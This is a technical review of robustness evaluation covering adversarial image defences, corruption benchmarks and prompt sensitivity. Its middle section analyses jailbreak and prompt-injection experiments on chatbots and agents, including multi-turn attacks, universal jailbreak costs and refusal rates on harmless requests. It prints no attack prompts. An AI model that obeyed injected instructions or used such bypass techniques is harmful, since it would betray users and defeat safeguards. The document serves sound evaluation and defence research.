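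*HEART library* recommends reporting performance as a function of the attacker's effort. The horizontal axis can also be the number of queries, which suits black-box attacks. All points on a curve must come from one network. *Catastrophic Overfitting* reports AutoAttack accuracies of 76.1%, 62.1% and 42.4% at ε = 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, but these figures evidently describe separate networks, each trained for its own ε. Clean accuracy also falls, from 89.0% to 79.8%, whereas it would be the same at every ε for a single network.

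### Broken defences and gradient masking

Many defences seemed to work because they disabled the attack that their developers used to test them. Suppose someone adds a layer to the two-unit network that rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. The answer at (0.5, 0.2) stays the same, but a tiny change in *x*₂ now has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. Because of this effect, called gradient masking, the tester would record the input as robust at ε = 0.3, although (0.5, −0.1) still produces a wrong answer. An attacker who knows about the rounding layer can ignore it when computing the gradient and find the error in three steps. An attack fitted to a particular defence in this way is called an adaptive attack.

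In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that the problem was common. According to Talluri, they broke seven defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Developers began to include adaptive attacks in their own evaluations, but Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that better adaptive attacks still broke many of the newer defences. Designing an adaptive attack takes skill and time, and developers have little incentive to break their own defences.

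An early version of the leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, from about late 2020, shows how little some published defences achieved. An undefended network had a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and an adversarial accuracy of 0% for perturbations of up to 8/255. Four defences had adversarial accuracies of 0.00%, 0.26%, 0.28% and 1.35%. The one at 0.26%, which had appeared at ICLR 2020, classified only 26 of 10,000 images correctly. By contrast, the PGD-based adversarial training that Madry and colleagues presented in 2018 scored 44.04%.

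Training can also mask gradients by accident. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack that needs little compute because it takes only one gradient step. In *Catastrophic Overfitting*, networks trained against FGSM reached 61.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 but 0.00% at 8/255, while their clean accuracy was still 84.9%. Talluri also cites Li and colleagues, who showed that TRADES, a widely used training method, masks gradients at some settings.

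Several checks can expose masking:

- **Compare white-box and black-box attacks.** The white-box attacker has more information, so if the black-box attack succeeds more often, the gradients are misleading.
- **Increase ε until the attack must succeed.** At an L∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, accuracy should fall to 10% or below, and a higher figure means that the attack is failing to find perturbations that certainly exist.
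- **Add steps and random restarts.** If accuracy keeps falling, the original search was too short.
- **Bypass suspicious components.** The tester replaces a layer that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and keeps the real layer when checking the answer.

Passing all of these makes masking less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Randomised defences need further care. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to an image, then uses a generative model to clean it up before classification. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found that earlier evaluations had computed gradients through the clean-up process incorrectly and judged each image on a single random run. With both faults corrected, the apparent robustness collapsed. Single runs can overstate robustness because an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. If a perturbed image causes an error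 in 30% of runs, a one-run test records it as correct 70% of the time, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

### The RobustBench leaders

RobustBench ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models in four of the RobustBench rankings. The table shows the most robust model in each ranking.

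| Data | Norm and ε | Models | Leader's clean accuracy | Leader's adversarial accuracy | Mean adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 46.7% |

All four leaders use *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), a technique added to networks after adversarial training. It replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with the average itself, so that an attacker can't exploit small variations there. This raised the record adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%, and the adversarial accuracy of a Swin-L network on ImageNet from 59.56% to 62.12%.

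The output is constant near the average, so the gradient there is zero, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the technique masks gradients. They therefore ran two of the checks above. Black-box attacks also succeeded less often against the modified networks, which masking alone would not explain. An adaptive attack on a smaller ResNet-18 lowered the modified network's accuracy slightly but left it well above the original's. This is reasonable evidence that part of the gain is real. However, the defence's developers designed the adaptive attack themselves, as in many of the cases that Tramèr and colleagues later overturned.

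Small differences between the leading models also depend on the test images. *EasyRobust* (2025) describes RobustBench's ImageNet sample as 5,000 images, and the unmodified Swin-L scored 59.56% on that benchmark. The same network scored 62.3% on the 1,000 images in Reznik and colleagues' table, a difference as large as the gain from MeanSparse. The 95% margin of error for 1,000 images is about 3 points, so chance could explain the difference, and models this close can be ranked reliably only on identical images.

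### The scaling study and its human comparison

The record that MeanSparse improved on came from Bartoldson and colleagues, who wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas of the form

loss = *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ + *E*,

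where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while *E* is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. Translated into accuracy, the fitted floor put the limit near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. This is a long extrapolation, since their own best network used a little over 10²¹ operations.

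To find out why there might be a limit, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. On the 2,629 images, people did 25% worse with the attacked versions than with the originals. Some perturbations had changed what the picture appeared to show, even at 8/255.

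Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because too few of the raters (people and the language model GPT-4) could recognise the original object. In 39% of these, most people made the same mistake as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's adversarial accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This adjustment relies on very few raters, all of whom knew the purpose of the study. Invalid images are still a serious problem for the benchmark, because a network loses a point for classifying them as people do.

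Progress on the leaderboard has since been slow. MeanSparse added 1.6 points within months, but Bunzel found no RobustBench entry more recent than 2024. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the difficulty. Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class vary along roughly 20 independent directions, whereas the images that a standard network confidently assigns to a class vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available. Almost any picture is therefore close to some image that the network would confidently classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions had higher adversarial accuracy, but even the most robust ones had far more than natural images do. This correlation is consistent with the explanation but does not prove that the extra directions cause the errors.

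### Whether small perturbations represent real attackers

An attacker who uses PGD on a photograph needs to edit the digital file, while one who puts a sticker on a traffic sign changes what the camera sees. The sticker can turn white pixels black, a change of 1 in the L∞ norm, far above 8/255, but it covers only part of the picture and has to work from many angles and in different light. A network's accuracy at 8/255 therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on its accuracy against stickers.

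Attackers may also choose between methods. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the worst case for each model, accuracy fell below the level of random guessing.

Reznik and colleagues dropped the limit on perturbation size. They used an image generator and a search that needs no gradients, so gradient masking couldn't interfere. Each search looked for an image that two robust classifiers would confidently label differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a share of the 1,008 resulting images. On the images made to set it against another classifier, each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the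 time.

The first result is less bad than it sounds, because the two classifiers always give opposite answers. Each human choice agrees with exactly one of them, so their average agreement has to be 50%. The experiment does show that none of the four classifiers was consistently closer to human judgement than the others. The more informative test used 17 other robust models that played no part in making the images. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. High adversarial accuracy had not given these models human-like categories, although the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs, since the search selected images on which robust classifiers disagree.

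Defenders of the benchmark reply that a narrow threat model makes progress measurable. RobustBench argues that adaptive evaluations are valuable but too slow to standardise, and that a fixed attack can estimate robustness accurately if the benchmark restricts which models it admits, for example by excluding classifiers whose gradients are zero. With the norm, ε and attack fixed, anyone can repeat a measurement and compare a 2018 defence with a 2024 one. The test can also show that a network is insecure, though not that it is secure. A network that fails against an attacker limited to changes of up to 8/255 also fails against one who can make those changes and others.

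The reply justifies using the benchmark to reject weak defences, but passing it is only weak evidence of robustness to attackers with other capabilities. Developers can also optimise their defences against a fixed attack. *RobustBench* acknowledges this risk and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's output suggests an overestimate. The leaderboard then shows the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained. For the leading model in late 2020, it showed 65.87% from the developers' own attack instead of AutoAttack's 65.88%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

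## Attack experiments on language models and agents: success rate and cost

Testers of image classifiers limit the attacker to changes of a certain size, such as 8/255 per pixel value. That limit has no useful counterpart for text, because words can't change by small amounts and the size of an edit doesn't show how much the meaning has changed. Changing one letter can reverse a sentence's meaning by turning "now" into "not". A paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. Someone attacking a chatbot also writes the whole message, so there is no original that the attack must stay close to. There is also no single correct label to preserve, since a chatbot can answer the same request acceptably in many ways.

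Testers specify a set of forbidden outcomes, an attempt budget and a judge, instead of a norm and an ε. A forbidden outcome might be producing usable instructions for making a nerve agent or, for an AI agent that handles email, sending a private file to a stranger. The budget is the number of tries the attacker gets. The judge is the person or program that decides whether the forbidden outcome occurred.

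Most tests concern one of two attacks. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request that its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or other material that an agent reads while working for somebody else.

### Success per attempt, per task and within *k* attempts

The same experiment can produce very different attack success rates, depending on what the tester counts:

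- **Per attempt:** successful attempts divided by all attempts.
- **Per task:** tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded, divided by all tasks.
- **Within *k* attempts:** the per-task rate when every task gets exactly *k* attempts.

An attack's success rate depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per task. Suppose testers make 100 attempts on each of ten forbidden tasks, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 2%, but the share of tasks with at least one success is 10% if all 20 successes fall on one task and 100% if they are spread evenly. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes a public competition in which attackers caused about one violation per 25 chats, or 4%. The summary of his talk gives the overall success rate as 100%, presumably because every target failed at least once.

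If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success within *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For *p* = 2%, this gives 26% within 15 attempts and 87% within 100. A developer could truthfully publish any of the three figures.

### Why attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If attacks always succeed on one task in 50 and never on the others, the success rate is 2% for one attempt and still 2% within 100. Less extreme variation between tasks also makes the rate over repeated attempts lower than the formula predicts. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a success rate against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company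 Gray Swan. The formula would give about 3% within 15 attempts.

Attackers' success rates also vary. A competition panel on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, 2.8% of them successful. Only 1,179 participants (26%) had any success, although at the overall rate, 100 independent attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one. Some of the others may have given up after a few tries, but skill must also vary widely.

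Many attacks are also near-copies of each other. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools on the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions with new attacks. The version trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, while the other failed on 11. The test is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few techniques, so the number of successful attacks overstated how much they had covered.

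An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single messages and with whole conversations. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% with conversations. The conversations averaged about five messages, and five independent tries at 2.7% each would have a combined success rate of only 13%. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that many defences were far weaker against attackers who adapted than tests with fixed sets of attacks had suggested. Gradient masking had similarly made image classifiers look more robust than they were.

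The 87% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. Measuring the success rate within 100 attempts requires making all 100 attempts.

### Judge error

Early studies often counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock phrases of refusal. The HarmBench benchmark (Mazeika et al., 2024) used a language model trained to recognise harmful compliance. In the same year, Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT because existing judges counted vague or useless answers as successes. Their judge also scores how specific and convincing an answer is.

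Current judges still make mistakes. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, combined three automated scores: how fully a response complies, how relevant it is to the request, and how many of the expected harmful details it contains. A response had to pass all three. The team then compared the verdicts with human labels for 600 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that people considered harmless and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the true success rate is *t*, such a judge reports on average

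*t* × (1 − 0.236) + (1 − *t*) × 0.023.

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Share of reported successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 100% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 75% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 21% |
| 50% | 39.4% | 3% |

The judge's errors raise the reported attack success rate of a very secure model and lower that of a weak one. Testers can correct for this by solving the formula for *t*, which turns a reported 3.0% into about 1%. But if the false-positive rate were 3.0% instead of 2.3%, the corrected figure would be zero, so the correction is least reliable for the models with the lowest rates.

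False positives also build up over repeated attempts. With a false-positive rate of 2.3%, a model that never does anything harmful has a 29% chance of at least one false alarm in 15 attempts, if the errors are independent. A published attack success rate of 2% within 15 attempts is therefore credible only if the judge has a far lower false-positive rate, or if people check the successes.

Timm and colleagues' error rates may not carry over exactly to a full test run, because for two of the models they checked equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. Where attacks succeed less often than in this sample, the same judge would probably miss a larger share of the successes and wrongly flag a smaller share of harmless responses. The two human labellers also disagreed at times, although their agreement was high (0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

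### Refused harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so evaluations also need to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on weapons, terrorism and crime, pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, it might pair a request for a plan to commit a crime with a request for a historical account of one.

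For each adversarial prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response gives usable help. Three language models answer the questions, and the majority counts. The risk score is the average share of "yes" answers, while the over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. These are results for some older models:

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
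|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1 |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, but it refused about one in five harmless requests. A lower risk score doesn't always come with more of these refusals, since Claude 4 Opus did better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both measures. The risk score can't be read as an attack success rate, because a score of 50 could mean that half the responses gave complete help or that all of them gave half.

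For agents, the corresponding measure is how often the agent finishes the user's task during an attack. Help Net Security reports that PromptGuard, a filter that discards suspicious emails and documents, blocked one attack slightly more often than a rival defence. However, the agent it protected completed only 16% of its users' tasks, because the filter also discarded information the agent needed.

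### The price of a general bypass

Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt defeats them. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) explains that the practical aim is therefore to make finding such a prompt take more resources than attackers have. Experts' working time is one measure of those resources. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the UK AI Security Institute broke every model it tested, but that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

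FAR.AI measures the cost in dollars. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four leading models with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They prepared 1,500 attacks from publicly known techniques, 1,000 combined at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. An attack counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one area. To save money, the team first tried each attack on 8 requests per area. They tried the attacks that succeeded on at least half of those on 24 more, and ran only those that passed this second round on all 72.

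| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

At a 6.3% success rate, an attacker tries about 16 random attacks on Grok 4.5 for each one that works, so $58 comes to a little under $4 per attempt. This estimate leaves out the correction for redundant attacks in FAR.AI's formula. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes these costs as credits for using the models. The dollar figure therefore depends partly on what the developer charges, and doubling a model's price would make it look more secure even if its safeguards stayed the same.

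The 75% threshold protects the result from false positives, because a judge that wrongly flags 2.3% of responses will almost never lift a useless attack that high. False negatives matter much more, because the judge missed 33% of real successes in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, even an attack that always worked would score about 67% and fail to qualify. They evidently weren't, since ten expert attacks qualified in biology against an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, the fact that no expert attack qualified in biology against Grok 4.5 is weak evidence of better safeguards.

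The zero success rates for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are more convincing because they hold in all five areas. But even with no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the 95% Wilson interval reaches 0.4%, which would be more than 400,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses and didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

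FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every area, whereas the technical report requires success in only one. Although FAR.AI is a nonprofit, it has an interest in how people read the results, because it proposes that governments use its own minimum standard when they buy AI systems.

### Prompt injection within 15 attacks

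Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* explains that the tracker's prompt-injection figure is the probability that at least one of 15 different attacks compromises an agent. The lowest rates iAfrica lists are 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, a difference too small to rank them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, had the highest at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

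If the attempts were independent, these rates would correspond to about 0.16% per attempt for Gemini 4 Argon, 6.7% for Kimi and 17% for Nemotron. Allowing 15 attempts makes differences between the most secure models easier to see, but it makes the weakest models harder to tell apart because their rates are all close to 100%.

The attacks come from Gray Swan's public competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that in one of them, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded against every model. An earlier edition of the benchmark used 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios after duplicates were removed. In that edition, GPT-5.6 Sol had an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, which can be compared with the December figures only if the attacks are confirmed to be the same. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so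 that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to the developers it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among its customers and reports that the company raised $40 million. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. AI laboratories contribute to its competition prizes, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. The company also sells software that blocks prompt injections, so it benefits commercially from alarming results. Gray Swan says that it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection.

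### When two success rates can be compared

Two attack success rates are comparable only if the testers used the same goals, attempt budget and judge, and attackers of similar skill. Each of these can change the result more than the choice of model. Davies reports that one model took 5 hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In FAR.AI's test, expert attacks were universal 12 times as often as random attacks against Grok 4.5, and 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

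Benchmarks described as measuring the same thing can give very different results. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), from the security company Alice, tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 prompt-injection scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Gray Swan's lowest attack success rates are below 3%. Both results can be right, because the scenarios, attacks and criteria for failure differ.

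Models may rank differently on single-message tests than on conversation tests. In Cisco's study, Amazon's Nova Micro failed on 64.9% of single messages but only 30.9% of conversations, while GPT-5.4 failed more often in conversations. Extra tries can't make the same attack less successful, so the two tests must have differed in more than the number of messages.

Success rates are also comparable only when the tested systems use the same settings. Switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut its failure rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 in a browser, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone and in none of 129 scenarios with extra filters around the model switched on. The 3.7% rate is the relevant one for customers who use the model without those filters.

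## Controlled changes to inputs: performance drop, stability and sensitivity

Most of the input changes that a system encounters in use, such as fog on a road, microphone hiss or an unexpectedly worded question, are not attacks. Testers reproduce such changes by altering every item in a test set in the same way and comparing the results with those on the original set. Accuracy usually falls less than it does under attack, because testers do not search for the most damaging alteration to each item.

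### Performance drop on corrupted images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which many later tests of this kind have followed. It applies 15 corruptions, including noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five severities each, giving 75 altered copies of the set. Developers should not train on these corruptions, because doing so would make a network look more robust than it is.

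Fog hides more of an object than extra brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hardest corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For one corruption,

corruption error = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅),

where *E*ₛ is the tested network's error rate at severity *s* and *A*ₛ is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

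The relative mCE measures the drop instead. It subtracts each network's error rate on clean images before dividing. Suppose fog raises AlexNet's error rate from 43.5% to an average of 80%, and a newer network's from 23.9% to 62%. The newer network's corruption error is 62/80, or 78%. Its relative corruption error is 38.1/36.5, or 104%, because it lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet did. The published results show the same pattern for ResNet-50:

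| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors on corrupted images than AlexNet, but only because its error rate on clean images is lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two. DenseNet-121 is slightly worse than ResNet-50 on clean images but better on corrupted ones, so someone choosing between them by clean accuracy alone would pick the worse model for bad conditions.

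A small drop can also mislead. A model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% in fog loses twice as much as one that falls from 70% to 65%, yet it is still 20 points more accurate in fog. A rule that allows a drop of at most 8 points would pass the worse model and fail the better one. Anyone who sets a limit on the drop therefore also needs to set a minimum accuracy. The drop is still useful to a buyer because it measures how far a clear-weather score overstates performance in fog.

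This problem occurs with real driving software. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested predictors, programs that predict where road users will move next. In one benchmark, they trained the predictors on ordinary scenes and tested them on crowded ones from which they had deleted every road user irrelevant to the car's decisions. The error in the predicted end position rose from 11.4 to 12.8 metres for a naive predictor, which ignores the map and all other road users, and from 2.4 to 2.9 metres for Wayformer, a better predictor. The naive predictor's error rose less in percentage terms (12% against 21%) but almost three times as much in metres. On the benchmark's stability score, which compares each predictor with a copy of itself trained and tested without the shift, the naive predictor beat three of the four better ones. Because a weak predictor has less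 room to get worse, Navarro and colleagues report a separate score for quality.

All these results depend on which changes the testers chose. ImageNet-C gives snow and JPEG compression equal weight, although a warehouse robot never operates in snow and may compress every image it takes. A developer who knows how often each corruption occurs can weight the error rates accordingly. ImageNet-C also applies its corruptions one at a time, apart from light JPEG compression of every image. ISO/IEC require testers to evaluate perturbations separately and in meaningful combinations, such as fog at night. Computer-generated fog may affect a network differently from real fog.

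### Flip rate

To count the answers that change even when accuracy does not, Hendrycks and Dietterich made a second dataset, ImageNet-P, in which each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames. From one frame to the next, the picture slides by a pixel, tilts slightly or gets a little brighter. The flip probability is

(number of frames whose label differs from the previous frame's) / (number of frames after the first),

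counted over all sequences. If a network labels five frames "cat, cat, dog, cat, cat", the label changes in two of four comparisons, which gives 50%. For sequences of random noise, the tester compares each frame with the clean original instead, because one noise pattern does not develop out of another. By that rule the same five labels give 25%, so a report has to state which comparison it used.

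A network's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten kinds of perturbation. As a picture was gradually rescaled, ResNet-18 changed its label between 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames, or almost five times in a 31-frame sequence. ResNet-50 had a mean flip rate of 58%, so it was much more stable than AlexNet, even though its accuracy dropped slightly more under corruption. Adding batch normalisation, a common training technique, to VGG-19 made it more robust to corruptions but less stable under small perturbations, so robustness to corruption and stability need to be measured separately.

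Some testers also count changes in confidence as instability. A code library listed in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines stability as how little both the prediction and its probabilities change under natural perturbation. By this definition, a classifier that keeps the label "cat" while its confidence falls from 95% to 55% is not fully stable.

### Metamorphic tests

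A flip rate, like other measures of stability, requires no correct labels. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. When they don't know the right output for an input, they check a relation that must hold between the outputs for two related inputs. For example, if all the streets are two-way, a route planner should find the same shortest distance from A to B as from B to A, and an engineer can check this without knowing the correct distance.

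In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to language software with a method called CheckList. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as adding a typing error. A directional test makes a change that should either move the output in one particular direction or leave it the same. They ran both kinds of test on commercial programs that rate the tone of a text, using unlabelled tweets sent to airlines. The table gives the share of tweets on which each program failed.

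| Change to the tweet | Expected result | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Same tone | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Add a random web address or user name | Same tone | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Replace a place name | Same tone | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add an insult such as "You are lame." | Not more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

A program fails the last test only if its score becomes more positive by over 0.1, but Google's program still failed on more than a third of the tweets. These results date from 2019, but the tests found errors that ordinary accuracy figures did not show. In a trial with language-software practitioners, those who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

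A metamorphic test is valid only if the change to the input does not change the correct answer. Swapping two neighbouring letters can change a word's meaning, as when "united" becomes "untied" or "marital" becomes "martial". If 2% of the altered items have a new correct answer, a perfect system fails 2% of the tests. Testers therefore need people to read a sample of the altered items, particularly when a language model has written them.

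A model can pass this test and still give wrong outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested a version of the language model BERT trained to rate tone. It changed its rating on only 10.2% of tweets when they replaced neutral words with other neutral words. But on simple neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", it failed to give a neutral rating 94.6% of the time. Finding this fault required sentences whose correct rating was known in advance.

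### Prompt formats and paraphrases

Testers of language models often change the prompt around a question but not the question itself. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varies only spacing, capital letters, separators and numbering style. It defines the performance spread as the highest accuracy minus the lowest over a set of such formats. To save computing time, its program uses half of its allotted computation to search for the best format and the other half to search for the worst.

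Across ten random prompt formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread in performance was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. The choice of format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points, switching to another format put it at least 2 points behind in 14% of cases.

The spread is the gap between the best and worst scores, so it grows as testers add formats, and part of it is chance. If a model has an independent 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly under each of ten formats, the formats are equally good, but the expected spread is still about 4.5 percentage points. Spreads from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of formats and questions.

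Later work traced much of the sensitivity to how answers were scored. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small models multiple-choice science questions. When the prompt told the models to reason before answering, their average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%. The scoring program took the first character of each response as the answer, but the responses now began with words like "The" or "Let". A program that searched the same responses for a final answer put the average at 76%, so most of the drop was a scoring error.

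In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with another scoring method. They tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompts. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% when its answer was taken to be the option it assigned the highest probability. When a second language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models.

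Their own check by human raters casts some doubt on that conclusion. The raters judged answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and only 73% of the questions had the same verdict (right or wrong) under all 12 prompts. On a benchmark of very hard science questions, the share was 52%. If each prompt independently changed the verdict on 2.6% of questions, about 27% of questions would change at least once, but the average would stay stable because gains and losses would largely cancel. The average is therefore reliable for comparing models, although whether a single question is answered correctly may still depend on the prompt.

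Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that across four models, the interaction between the wording of the prompt and the particular question accounted for 54% of the variability per example, and for more than 70% on some tasks. The same wording helps with some questions and hurts with others, and is rarely the best or worst for all of them. In the extreme case, a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly under each of two wordings, but never the same ones. The spread between the two scores is then zero, even though the wording determines whether each answer is correct. Sadrieh therefore recommends measuring the variance for each question instead of the score under the worst wording.

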